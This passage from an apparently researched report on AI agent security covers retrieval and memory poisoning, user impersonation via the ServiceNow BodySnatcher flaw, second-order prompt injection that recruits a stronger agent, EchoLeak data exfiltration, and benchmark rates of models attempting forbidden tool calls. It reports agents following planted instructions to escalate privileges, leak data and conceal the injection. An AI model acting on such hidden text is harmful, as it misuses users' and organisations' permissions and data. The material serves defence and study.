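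With five false passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 questions (22%). A question counted as a success only if the answer gave the attacker's value and omitted the correct one in at least two of three runs. About 60% of the answers omitted the correct value, so the success rate greatly understates the damage. The wrong answers also sounded almost as confident as the right ones. Accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points under attack, but the share of strongly worded answers fell by only 4.3 points.

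One reason for the lower success rate may be that the system still retrieved the correct passages. Even a single false passage appeared among the sources for every answer, but alongside several accurate ones. When there were five, false passages made up about 42% of the sources. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) also found that attacks worked less often when researchers added more correct text to the store.

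A false update can get around this protection. Three further cases in the thesis included an invented notice that a 2026 amendment had changed a rule. One notice lowered the required height of roof-edge guarding from 1,100 mm to 1,000 mm. All 18 answers presented the false value as current. None of these attacks succeeded by the strict measure, because the answers still mentioned the old value as no longer applicable.

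The retailer's policy library has the same weakness. Every real policy change contradicts an older document, so the agent has to treat newer pages as replacing older ones. A false page saying that customers no longer need proof of return would look like an ordinary update.

### Planting a memory

Companies have already tried to plant memories in other people's AI assistants. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, written to do this. Many websites have buttons that offer to summarise a page with AI. The buttons Microsoft found opened the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, including a security vendor. A free software package made the buttons easy to add.

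Microsoft counted attempts to manipulate memory and says their effect varied between assistants and over time. Its examples of harm, such as a finance director choosing a supplier on biased advice, are hypothetical. The case therefore shows that businesses make these attempts, but not how often they succeed.

In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) measured attack success on six models current in spring 2026. They hid text in documents that a user might ask an assistant to read, such as news articles and legal filings. The text was meant to make the assistant save a false memory about the user, for instance that the user always wants exported files sent to a certain outside address. The attack worked only if the assistant saved the memory, retrieved it in a later conversation and acted on it.

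When the models controlled their own memory, they saved between 64% and 99.8% of the false preferences and beliefs. For memories meant to change an agent's actions, the rate ranged from 6.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97% for GPT-5.4. The researchers then placed false memories directly in the store and began new conversations. When the new task was related to a false memory, the system retrieved that memory at least 94% of the time, and the retrieved memory changed what the agent did in 60% to 89% of tests. When the task was unrelated, the system retrieved the memory only 13% to 18% of the time.

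When a separate program managed the memory, the complete attack on an agent's actions succeeded in 3% to 66% of related tasks, depending on the model. The researchers also took 25 attacks that had worked in the laboratory and tried them on the public websites of ChatGPT and Claude. On each site, 24 of them planted the memory.

A saved memory is harder to recognise as an attack than a false document, because it looks like something the user once said. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) finds that agents that readily save and retrieve memories do better on long tasks but are easier to poison. If the retailer let its agent keep notes about customers, it could limit the risk by allowing only a few kinds of note, such as a preferred language, and none about refunds or bank accounts. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend letting users and auditors see what a system has stored, why, when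 it expires and which tasks may use it.

### Protecting prompts and documents

The retailer should keep its system prompt apart from the order database, where the live application can read it but not change it. An injection flaw like Lilli's would then expose orders without letting the intruder change the agent's instructions. The policy library needs the same separation, with write access only for policy editors. *Oracle Poisoning* (2026), on attacks against agents' knowledge graphs, recommends giving the agent's own connection read-only access, which usually takes one settings change and causes no false alarms. An attacker could still get in through an editor's login or the program that imports documents.

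Version history lets the retailer see who changed a prompt and restore the old one. If it also records which version each conversation used, staff can find the customers who dealt with the altered agent and check their refunds.

To stop an altered prompt from running, the software can compute its hash each time it loads the prompt and compare it with the hash of the approved version. The retailer has to keep the approved hash where the database account can't write. *A2AS* (2025) applies this idea to every prompt a model receives. If a hash doesn't match, the software can reject the prompt and record the whole request for investigators.

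*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a hash chain for text that builds up during a conversation. Each new hash covers the latest entry and the previous hash, so changing an early entry breaks every later link. The system caught every attack in the researchers' own tests with no false alarms, but one of the two researchers works for a security company. An intact chain also shows only that nobody altered the text after it arrived.

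An alert should trigger whenever the live prompt differs from the approved one, even if an authorised account made the change. At xAI, someone got around the review, and in LiteLLM's October attack, the intruder turned off the approval rules. The alert should therefore run under a separate account and go to someone who can't release prompts.

Documents change more often than prompts, and checking where they came from can help a great deal. Yingyan He tested a filter that kept a passage from the model unless its document was on an approved list with a matching hash. The filter cut the success rate of an attack on the graph from 15.7% to 2.3%, and correct answers to the targeted questions rose from 42% to 86%. Another defence, which compared each answer with its cited sources, cut the attack's success rate to 4.6%, but mostly by refusing to answer. It refused 72% of the targeted questions,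 and accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 90% to 15%. A company buying such a product should ask for its refusal rate and accuracy as well as the attack success rate.

The filter also didn't check the descriptions in the graph. In the thesis's test with a genuine amendment left off the approved list, the filter held back the amendment's text, but the system still answered 17 of 20 questions about it correctly, compared with 3 when the amendment was absent, because the descriptions had carried its wording to the model. False text could reach the model the same way, so the retailer should approve documents before the system indexes them.

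Approval doesn't help much if the person who approves a document is dishonest. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) cites a test in which an insider with valid signing credentials succeeded as often as if there had been no defence. It proposes limiting how visible new items are until they pass further checks. For the retailer, that could mean requiring a second editor to confirm any new page that loosens a refund rule.

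Source labels show the model which text comes from outside. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a strict version, which put markers around each outside document and reminded the model not to save memories from it. The table gives the share of false preferences and beliefs that each model saved.

| Model | No defence | With labels | With labels, after the attacker adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 69.6% | 84.0% |
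| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 78.8% | 67.4% |

Labels worked very well for four models and poorly for the other two, probably because a label is only more text, which the model may not follow. A simple instruction against saving memories from outside text did much worse, and GPT-5.5 still saved 94.6%. The retailer would have to test labels on its own model and retest whenever the supplier changes it.

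If a false document gets through anyway, the retailer has to find it. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents a tool that traces a wrong answer to the documents most responsible for it. The tool relies on honest reports. A fraudster could report correct answers as wrong to get the real policy deleted, so an editor should read each document before removing it. The retailer should also keep tickets from the affected period out of the next training run. Otherwise the new model could learn the false policy from the agent's refunds.

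## Impersonating a user to an enterprise agent

An attacker can impersonate someone else without altering the model, its prompt or its documents. At the retailer, only staff may order a change of payout account, not customers. If the software identifies a fraudster to the agent as the support manager, the agent will make the change, and the change will pass a check on the manager's permissions.

### Which application is calling, and who is speaking

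Many employees use an enterprise agent from inside another program. Suppose the retailer's support staff can also message the agent from Slack, a workplace chat service. A program called an integration passes each message to the platform that runs the agent. The platform has to check that the message came from the retailer's Slack integration and identify the employee who wrote it.

The integration usually identifies itself with a secret, which works like a password for a program. The employee must be identified separately, by matching their Slack account to their account on the agent's platform. This is called account linking. Once the accounts are linked, the agent acts with the employee's rights instead of its own account's. This is called delegated identity, and it works only if the platform links the right accounts.

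If the platform misidentifies the application, any program on the internet can pose as the Slack integration and attribute its requests to any user. If it misidentifies the person, a stranger gets the support manager's rights through the real integration. In both cases, even a model that resisted every prompt injection would carry out the request, because it is a proper request that appears to come from someone with permission.

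Attackers have exploited both kinds of mistake. PointGuard AI's *AI Security Incident Tracker* lists a case from June 2026 in which Meta's account-recovery chatbot linked attackers' email addresses to other people's Instagram accounts without verifying ownership. The attackers took over up to 20,225 accounts. In November, Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) described attackers who used AI agents to search GitHub for application secrets. The agents then used those secrets to act as the applications inside the victims' organisations.

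### How ServiceNow's chatbot identified its callers

ServiceNow sells a platform on which large companies run IT support and other internal services. Its older chatbot, Virtual Agent, can only follow workflows that a developer has built, such as resetting a password or filing a ticket. Employees can reach it from Slack or Microsoft Teams. For each integration, the platform keeps a settings record with the integration's secret and the rule for linking outside users to ServiceNow accounts.

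ServiceNow later added AI agents that plan their own steps towards a goal. It also added connections, built on the chatbot's existing interface, so that outside AI agents could work with its own. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni discovered that these connections did not properly identify their callers. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-12420 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and AppOmni named it BodySnatcher.

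### Three weaknesses and an administrator account

The new connections all used the same fixed secret at every ServiceNow customer. Anyone who learned it could send messages to the chatbot of any company where the connections were active. The secret alone gave the sender no special access, because the chatbot still treated them as an unidentified outsider.

Account linking was also weak. The platform required only an email address, with no password or second factor, such as a code from the employee's phone. If the address belonged to an employee, the platform treated the rest of the conversation as coming from that employee.

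An outsider needed the shared secret to reach the linking step. Even with both weaknesses combined, AppOmni considered the risk fairly small. If the chatbot could hand conversations over to the company's human support staff, an impersonator could write to them in an administrator's name and ask for a favour. The replies went to an address fixed in the settings, so the impersonator would never see them.

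The most serious damage came from an example agent that ServiceNow supplied with its AI software. The agent had a tool that could create records in any table of the customer's database. This adds little risk if only administrators can use the agent, since they can already create those records. The interface intended for outside agents also required a ServiceNow login.

But Costello found that the chatbot could start the same agents through an internal workflow, without that login. The agent only had to be active, and the user in the conversation had to have the necessary permissions. This worked even if the company had never made the agent available in a chat channel.

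ServiceNow stores user accounts and their roles in database tables, so a tool that can create any record can also create an administrator account. In a demonstration, Costello started without an account, posed as an existing administrator, and had the agent create a new account with the administrator role. He then set the new account's password through the ordinary reset function and logged in.

The agent asked for confirmation before creating each record, but it asked Costello, the person in the conversation. He couldn't see the question but could still answer it. A confirmation step can catch an agent's own mistakes, but it doesn't stop an impersonator unless the question reaches the real administrator separately, for example on their phone.

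Requiring everyone to use the company's central login service would not have been a reliable defence either. AppOmni points out that an attacker could have told the agent to change the login settings.

### Disclosure, severity and known attacks

AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. On 30 October, ServiceNow fixed it on the customer systems it hosts by replacing the secret and removing the example agent, and emailed customers about the flaw. Companies that run ServiceNow on their own machines had to install an update.

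ServiceNow published its record of the flaw, reproduced in GCVE (2026), on 12 January 2026. It rated the severity at 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS 4.0, the standard scale for software flaws. According to the record, an outsider could impersonate another user and do whatever that user was entitled to do. Unlike AppOmni's account, the record doesn't mention a new administrator account, but the two are compatible because an administrator is entitled to create other administrators.

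AppOmni, which sells protection for ServiceNow agents, also calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far. Its account gives much stronger evidence for the attack than for that ranking.

Nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation on 14 January 2026. However, Costello told TechInformed that conversation logs don't show whether someone has impersonated the user, so a company could have missed an attack.

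The flaw may still matter to companies that never installed the update. GCVE also lists a score from EPSS, a statistical model that estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw within the next 30 days. On 8 November 2026, more than a year after the fix, the score was 53%, higher than the scores of almost 99% of other flaws. The score is a forecast and does not mean that anyone has observed an attack.

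### What the agent added to an ordinary login flaw

Shared passwords and weak identity checks are old problems with long-established remedies. Without the agent, this flaw let an outsider send misleading messages to support staff, but adding the agent made it possible for the same kind of message to trigger database writes.

The agent also made up for the attacker's inability to see replies. Giving the new account a role required its identifier, which the platform never showed the attacker. The agent had the identifier because it had just created the account, and it could assign the role by itself. A traditional chatbot with fixed workflows would not have connected the two steps unless a developer had programmed it to.

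The agent made the power to write to every table available through a channel that had previously offered only a few fixed tasks. The underlying defect, however, is not specific to AI agents, since any program with that power would have been just as dangerous behind the same identity check. ServiceNow's classification of the flaw lends this some support, because "Execution with Unnecessary Privileges" is a category that predates AI agents.

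A company that connects an agent to an existing chat channel should therefore reconsider how the channel identifies people. Matching an email address may be tolerable when the worst outcome is a false support ticket. Costello told TechInformed that an attacker can do more damage the more agents a company has built for powerful or sensitive work. This means the same identity flaw can become more dangerous as the company adds such agents, even if the login code doesn't change.

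### The flaws of August and September 2026

On 27 August 2026 ServiceNow disclosed four more vulnerabilities. SOCRadar's *ServiceNow Patches Multiple CVSS 10.0 Flaws* (2026) reports that three received the maximum CVSS score. Techzine's *ServiceNow patches four vulnerabilities in the Now Platform and AI Platform* reports that ServiceNow found all four through its own research and its disclosure programme for outside researchers.

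Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, republishes ServiceNow's descriptions of the three:

- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18885* (2026) covers a flaw that could let an outsider run their own code on the platform and read or change data.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-74820* (2026) covers SQL injection, the kind of flaw that CodeWall's agent found in McKinsey's Lilli.
- INCIBE's *CVE-2026-18886* (2026) covers an access-control flaw that could let an outsider create or modify data and so gain privileges. The title of ServiceNow's own record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Privilege Escalation via System Configuration Image Upload Processor* (2026), places it in a component that handles uploaded images.

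ServiceNow calls the affected product its AI Platform, but none of these descriptions involves an agent or a false identity. An attacker who can run code or database commands directly does not need to pose as an administrator. Requiring a second factor for account linking would have stopped BodySnatcher, but it would not have helped here, where customers depended on the software update.

Microsoft disclosed its own maximum-severity flaw, CVE-2026-85889, on 17 September. It affected Azure AI Foundry, a platform on which companies build and run AI applications and agents. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Patches CVSS 10.0 Azure AI Foundry Flaw Enabling Unauthorized Privilege Escalation* (2026) quotes the advisory, which attributes the flaw to "missing authentication for critical function". This means the function didn't check who was calling it, whereas ServiceNow's connections had checked identity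 but accepted very weak proof. Microsoft's description doesn't name the function, so it is unclear whether an attacker could have reached customers' agents through it.

The two cases have similar severity scores. The US National Vulnerability Database gives BodySnatcher 9.8 on CVSS version 3.1, the version Microsoft also used. According to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-85889* (2026), the Foundry flaw has the same ratings for ease of attack and damage. Its score rises to 10.0 only because of a different rating for "scope", which records whether the harm can spread beyond the flawed component. Neither score reflects which agents a company has built or what they can do.

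The Foundry flaw was one of 18 in Microsoft's cloud services that the company disclosed that day. 三村 (2026), in *Microsoft、Azure・Copilotなど18件の脆弱性を修正*, counts 13 that allowed privilege escalation and seven with the maximum score. Foundry had also needed fixes in the spring. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-32213* (2026) records an April flaw in Foundry's authorization, which determines what a caller may do. That flaw also scored 10.0. In May, Microsoft's *Azure AI Foundry Elevation of Privilege Vulnerability* (2026) described faulty access control in agents that customers had published to Microsoft 365.

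Neither vendor knew of attacks using the August or September flaws when it disclosed them. Microsoft had already fixed Foundry on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. ServiceNow updated the systems it hosts, but customers who run their own copies had to install the update themselves. Such customers may have little time before attacks begin. ServiceNow announced a different critical flaw on 13 July 2026, and a week later an update to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *ServiceNow security advisory (AV26-693)* (2026) cited reports that attackers were exploiting it.

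### A control and a log entry for each step

Each step in BodySnatcher depended on the one before, so a company could have stopped the attack at several points. Costello recommends looking for administrator actions from unusual internet addresses and for new accounts with outside email addresses. The other log entries in the table are inferred from how the attack works, and a company would have to confirm that its systems record them.

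| Step in the attack | Control | Log entry that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Pose as a trusted application | A different secret for each customer and integration, replaced regularly | A call from an address the integration never uses, or through a connection nobody set up |
| Link to an administrator's account | A second factor | A new link to an administrator's account without a completed second-factor check |
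| Start a powerful agent | Approval before release, and retirement of unused agents | A run by an agent that has been idle for months, or from a channel where the company never offered it |
| Create an administrator | Tools that can't write to the tables for accounts and roles | A new account with an outside email address that receives the administrator role soon afterwards |
| Log in as the new administrator | An alert to the existing administrators | A password reset on a brand-new account, then a login from an unfamiliar address |

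**Secrets.** If every customer has its own secret, a leak at one company doesn't expose the others. Replacing secrets regularly limits how long a stolen one works. Neither measure prevents theft, as the attackers in Microsoft's report showed by searching GitHub. The secret should therefore identify only the application and never be used to prove who is speaking.

**Account linking.** AppOmni believes a mandatory second factor would have stopped the attack at the impersonation stage. ServiceNow customers can turn on this requirement for any integration, but the script that links the accounts must also carry out the check. The simplest test is to try linking an account with only its email address and confirm that the attempt fails. AppOmni prefers authenticator apps to text messages, which attackers can intercept by taking over a phone number.

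The retailer needs the same protection for its customers. If it let them reach the agent through a messaging app and matched them by email address, anyone who knew a customer's email address could see that person's orders. The customer should have to log in to the retailer's website once to confirm the link between their messaging account and their customer account.

**Narrow tools.** The retailer's agent should have one tool for issuing refunds and another for looking up orders. A general tool for writing to the database would be quicker to build, but it would let an impersonator do anything the tool's account is permitted to do. Even a narrow tool will carry out a harmful request from an impersonator, which is one reason to also check each action outside the model.

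ServiceNow removed its example agent, but customers can build equally powerful ones. ServiceNow's management console, AI Control Tower, can require a designated reviewer to approve each agent before release. The reviewer should ask what the agent could do if the person talking to it were an impostor. TechInformed quotes Eric Woodruff of the identity-security company Semperis, who says he has often seen business teams buy an AI system, "just point it at everything", and discover only afterwards that the permissions on their data were too loose.

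**Retirement.** BodySnatcher let an attacker use an active agent even if the company had never offered it to anyone. Costello therefore advises companies to deactivate or delete agents they no longer need. ServiceNow's console lists agents that nobody has used for more than 90 days. Some will be idle for a good reason. If the retailer had an agent for Christmas returns, for example, it could switch the agent off in February and review its permissions before switching it on again in December.

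A suspected impersonation is hard to investigate because the impostor's requests are recorded under the employee's name. The retailer should also record the integration, the internet address, the linking event and the agent, so that investigators can find everything the agent did through the suspect link and ask the employee which requests were genuine. Before restoring the connection, they should cancel the link, replace the integration's secret, and remove any accounts or permissions the impostor created, since these would keep working after the link was cancelled.

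## How hidden instructions make an agent misuse its permissions

BodySnatcher worked because ServiceNow's software accepted a false identity. An attacker can do similar damage without one, by hiding instructions in text that an agent will read while working for someone else. An agent that follows them uses its own permissions, or that person's, for the attacker.

### Why a model can't just ignore instructions in documents

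In ordinary software, each piece of data has a fixed role. A retailer's warehouse program prints a customer's delivery note on a label, and nothing in the note can make the program issue a refund. An agent's model reads the note in the same sequence of text as its instructions, so the note can influence the next tool call.

The retailer couldn't solve this problem by training the model to obey only the system prompt and the user, because its policy library is full of instructions that the agent is supposed to follow, such as asking for a photograph before refunding a damaged item.

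*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to follow a recipe from a website. The agent should follow the page's instruction about oven temperature, even though a stranger wrote it. If the page also tells the agent to email out customer data, the agent should not comply. Both instructions come from the same kind of source, so a filter that checks only the source must block both or allow both. The agent has to judge whether an instruction serves the user's task, and attackers try to corrupt that judgment.

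### Two definitions of escalation

Siu and colleagues define a confused deputy in terms of permissions. Let R be the set of permissions in a system, so that (a, b) ∈ R means that a may access b. An agent becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a resource for a user and

(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee asks an agent for everyone's salaries. The employee does not have permission to read the personnel database, but the agent does, and it reveals the salaries.

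Ji and colleagues start from the request instead. For a request q, they write T_q for the smallest set of actions needed to fulfil it. An action can be a tool call, including the values in it, or a message to another agent. The agent escalates its privileges if it takes any action τ for which

τ ∉ T_q.

Permissions are not part of this definition. Suppose the retailer's support manager asks the agent to summarise a ticket, and text in the ticket makes the agent change the customer's payout account. The manager is allowed to change payout accounts, so there is no confused deputy in the first sense. But summarising the ticket doesn't require changing the account, so the action is an escalation in the second sense.

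| What happens at the retailer | User lacks the permission, agent has it | Action outside what the request needs |
|---|---|---|
| A customer asks the agent to change a payout account, and it does | Yes | No |
| The manager asks for a summary of a ticket, and text in the ticket makes the agent change a payout account | No | Yes |
| A customer asks where a parcel is, and text in the order record makes the agent change a payout account | Yes | Yes |

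The second definition gives an odd result in the first row, because a customer's request to change the account needs that change. Ji and colleagues count malicious users as a threat, but in their example the attacker's text is mixed into somebody else's request. The retailer needs the first definition to cover a customer who simply asks for something forbidden.

Siu and colleagues classify the manager's case as indirect prompt injection, which they define as an instruction from an unauthenticated source leading to an action that doesn't serve the user's task.

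The first definition is much easier to apply because most companies already record who may access what, but nobody lists the actions that each request needs. Ji and colleagues assume an imaginary perfect judge, or oracle, that supplies T_q, though they acknowledge that T_q is often unknown in advance. A developer could guess that "where is my parcel?" needs one order lookup, but a request to resolve a customer's complaint might need a refund, a replacement or only an apology.

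Siu and colleagues also rely on oracles, which real defences can only approximate. One identifies the text that caused an action, and another traces where that text came from. Three more judge the goal of the request, the steps so far and the next step.

Even the definitions can misclassify small changes to a legitimate action. In one example from Siu and colleagues, a user asks an agent to order ingredients for dinner, and an instruction on the recipe page specifies which of the user's payment cards to use. They call this a violation, but their final formula accepts an instruction from any source if the resulting action serves the task, so it would allow this purchase. The definition by Ji and colleagues includes the values in a tool call, so it can classify this case correctly, but only if the oracle can identify the right card. The same problem would arise at the retailer if a manager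 requested a genuine change of payout account and text in the ticket substituted the fraudster's account number.

### Five routes to the agent

Ji and colleagues went through every kind of message in their model of an agent system and found five ways to cause an escalation.

| Route | Example at the retailer |
|---|---|
| User messages | A customer types instructions meant to override the refund rules |
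| Tool results | The agent looks up an order, and its delivery note contains instructions |
| Retrieved documents | A policy editor imports a supplier's returns guide that contains instructions |
| Messages between agents | An agent that sorts tickets asks the payments agent for a refund that nobody requested |
| Untrusted agents | A translation agent from an outside vendor looks up orders it has no reason to see |

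They assume that the tools are trustworthy and that an agent stays within its task unless outside text or a malicious agent's configuration diverts it. Their analysis therefore excludes models with a backdoor from poisoned training, although such a model could make the same tool call.

The researchers tested existing defences in a smart home where guests may leave messages but only the owner may open the front door. The guest tried to get the agent to open it. The first defence, SecAlign, fine-tunes a model to resist injected instructions. The attack was still practical against SecAlign when the researchers joined the guest's text to a request from the owner.

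IsolateGPT, the second defence, runs each tool in its own compartment under a central planner and flags calls that are not in the plan. The door still opened when a poisoned document reached either the planner or a temporary compartment. The planner had set up that compartment to handle the steps between tool calls, and it lacked detailed permission checks.

The third, CaMeL, decides the order of tool calls from the owner's request alone, before any outside text can interfere. The owner asked the agent to give a daughter access and said that her ID was in a recent message. Text in that message replaced her ID with the attacker's. CaMeL then made the planned calls in the planned order and gave the attacker access.

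These demonstrations show that the gaps exist, but not how often an attacker could use them. The CaMeL result matters most for the retailer because it shows the payout-number substitution in another setting. Even when the list of tools is fixed in advance, an attacker can still change the values passed to them.

To test the attack routes that involve several agents, Ji and colleagues used AIOS-AutoGen, software in which each agent's messages go to all the others. They installed a third-party web-search agent whose system prompt, hidden from the user, told it to request before each search that the front door be unlocked. The search agent had no access to the lock, but the smart-lock agent did, and it unlocked the door because another agent had asked. A search agent without the malicious prompt caused the same result after reading a web page with planted text. The attacks also worked in standard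 AutoGen and in a system where agents message each other individually.

### A ticket that recruited a stronger agent

In November 2025, AppOmni published a case of this kind in Now Assist, ServiceNow's widely used AI software for businesses. Aaron Costello, who also found BodySnatcher, discovered the technique while testing the software and calls it second-order prompt injection. The attacker stores instructions in a record and waits for an agent to read them on behalf of a user with more privileges than the attacker. That agent then brings in other agents to do what it can't.

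Before the attack, Costello set up two of ServiceNow's ready-made agents so that only an administrator could use them. One reads incident tickets and categorises them. The other can read, create and update records in any table for tickets and similar tasks.

1. A user who could file tickets, but not read other people's, filed one with instructions in its description.
2. The administrator asked the first agent to deal with that ticket.
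3. The agent read the description, which presented copying the contents of a restricted ticket as a necessary part of the job.
4. The agent couldn't do this alone, so the software found the second agent and passed the work to it.
5. The second agent read the restricted ticket and copied its contents into the attacker's ticket, where the attacker could read them.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on throughout. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records to an outside address.

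Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of the person who started the conversation. This is usually safer than giving an agent a powerful account of its own, because a customer or junior employee who asks for something forbidden will be refused. Here it helped the attacker, because the administrator was allowed to read the restricted ticket and edit the attacker's ticket, so every permission check correctly passed. Nothing improper occurred by the first definition, but the agents acted improperly by the second, because they took at least two actions that weren't needed to categorise a ticket.

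### Default settings that connected the agents

For the attack to work, the two agents had to be able to find each other, and three default settings allowed this. Both language models that customers could choose for these conversations supported what ServiceNow calls agent discovery. Agents published to the same channel, such as the standard chatbot, automatically joined the same team. Publishing an agent also made it discoverable to its teammates.

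An administrator could publish a harmless ticket reader in January and a powerful record editor in June, and connect them unintentionally. Reviewing either agent alone would miss the problem, because the ticket reader can't edit anything and the record editor might never read text from outsiders unless another agent passes it on.

When Costello reported this, ServiceNow confirmed that the behaviour was intended and clarified its documentation. Its argument is reasonable, since the feature is meant to hand work to better-suited agents and customers can change the settings. But according to AppOmni, most users and even administrators don't know about the background components that find agents and delegate tasks to them. If so, they are unlikely to turn off connections they don't know they have made. AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, and its report describes a test on its own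 set-up, not an attack on a customer.

Costello mainly advises companies to use supervised mode, which asks a person to approve each action, for any tool that changes records or sends email. The approval request would go to the real administrator who started the conversation, rather than to an impostor as in BodySnatcher, and the administrator might wonder why summarizing a ticket requires editing a record. One system setting can remove this protection by letting all of an agent's tools run unsupervised if any one of them does. It is off by default, and companies should check that it still is.

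Costello also recommends dividing agents into teams that each have one narrow job. The ticket reader would still follow the planted text, but it would have no other agent to ask for help. If the retailer added an agent to sort incoming tickets, it should keep that agent off the payments agent's team, because customers write most of what the sorting agent reads.

### Leaking data without a sending tool

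Even a single agent with read-only access can leak data. In June 2025, Aim Security's research group, Aim Labs, disclosed a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. The attacker only had to email an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve that email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email then led Copilot to put confidential information in the web address of an image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, which sent the address and the information in it outside the company.

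The employee didn't have to click on anything or open the email. Aim Labs had to get past protections including a classifier that looks for injected instructions, a filter that removes outside links and a browser rule that limits where images may come from. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, fixed it on its own servers and said no customers were affected. Another Copilot flaw, SearchLeak, followed in 2026.

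Checking the user's permissions wouldn't have helped in EchoLeak either, because the employee was allowed to read everything that Copilot read. The harm came from where the information went. Siu and colleagues have a separate rule for this, data isolation, which requires R to permit each piece of information in a tool call to flow from its source to its destination. The rule covers tool calls, but in EchoLeak the data left through the display of an ordinary answer. A company that lists its agent's tools and finds none that can send messages could wrongly conclude that the agent can't leak anything.

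### From text to running code

A flaw in Semantic Kernel, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for building agents, could let an attacker run code, not just misuse a tool. In versions of the toolkit's Python edition before 1.39.4, an attacker could do this through the filter that narrows a search of its in-memory document store.

A search filter might restrict results to one city, and some software runs such filters as program code. This poses little risk when a developer writes the filter. But in an agent, the model often fills in the filter's values from the conversation or a document, so a stranger's text can end up in the code that the machine runs.

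An attacker who gets this far no longer needs to persuade the model, because their code has the permissions of the program that runs the agent and can read any passwords stored there. If the retailer had built the £200 refund limit into the agent's refund tool, the attacker could bypass the tool and use its login to the payment system directly. A limit enforced by the payment system would still hold. Developers can fix the flaw itself the way web developers learned to prevent SQL injection, by treating the values as data and never running them as code. They have to treat everything a model produces this way, even when the user is trusted.

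### How often models attempt unauthorised calls

These cases don't show how likely a given model is to follow planted instructions. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) reports a test of 27 models, each given text written to provoke a forbidden tool call. The 12 cheaper models, which companies might choose for high-volume traffic, attempted the call in an average of 60.3% of trials, compared with 18.9% for the 15 flagship models.

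The averages hide large differences between models. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the call every time, while Gemini 3.1 Pro never did. Some flagship models also did badly, so paying for a larger model may not solve the problem, and the retailer would have to test the one it plans to use.

How the attacker presents the request also makes a big difference. In related tests, Mellafe Zuvic compared crude demands with text that described the same forbidden action as a step the user's task required. The second approach raised the rate of attempted forbidden calls from 28.3% to 100% for GLM-4.7 and from 2.7% to 45.9% for Mistral Large. Gemma 3 12B resisted every crude demand but attempted the forbidden call in 57.1% of trials when the text presented it as part of the task. The one exception was Latam-GPT, a model for Latin America, which became more vulnerable in English but less vulnerable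 in Spanish, possibly because the test set-up made it harder for the model to produce a valid tool call.

These rates count attempts in a sandbox where no payment could go through, so they are not rates of successful theft. In the related tests, one researcher wrote all the attacks, the text was always delivered the same way, and each conversation lasted one turn. The comparison between cheap and flagship models has no confidence interval. It sorts models by price and suitability for heavy use because companies rarely disclose which models they run. The gap between the two averages is too large to dismiss, but the exact figures would probably differ with another set of attacks.

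Attack success rates are lower in other tests, partly because the tests count different things. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to attack a range of models. It calculates the success rate by dividing successful attacks by all chats with a model, including those in which the attacker never submitted anything. Success also required more than the harmful action. In some scenarios, the agent had to hide the injection from the user too. By this strict measure, attacks on agents that use tools succeeded 4.82% of the time, the highest rate of any setting in the competition. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 carried out the harmful action in 1% to 3% of cases, compared with about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

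*INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark with 40 tasks, found that 19.6% of attacked runs were compromised according to a language model judge, and 15.4% according to a fixed set of rules. Models almost never refused outright. GPT-4o mini refused in 0.1% of runs and was compromised in 33.8%. Security tasks were not consistently safer than others, and almost half of the attacks on one of them succeeded.

Users may not notice an attack if the agent still completes their task. In *INFUSE*, GPT-5 often treated planted instructions as a legitimate preliminary step, carried them out, and then did what the user had asked. It completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs. A manager at the retailer who asked for a summary and received a good one would have no reason to check the payout accounts.

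### Better training and closer targets

Developers have made progress against the cruder attacks. OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, an automated attacker that it trained by self-play. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* cites an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI's report on its safety tests. The update puts the Sol version's failure rate against direct attacks at about 0.05%. Indirect attacks succeeded far more often, at average rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna. These rates come from OpenAI's own test environments and do not measure the chance of a breach at a customer.

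Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Opus 5.5 states that the model did at least as well as Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test it reports. In separate tests of coding and computer use, without the safeguards that Anthropic adds in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model tested. An agent that talks to customers needs to resist planted text and also refuse malicious users, which are different skills.

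*On Task, Off Track*, a benchmark from October 2026, suggests that the usual tests miss much of the remaining problem. It compares attacks that pursue a fixed goal with attacks that aim for an outcome close to the user's own task. In one version of the second kind, the agent does the task incorrectly, and in another it does something harmful. The table gives success rates within one attempt and within three on AgentDojo, a standard set of agent tasks.

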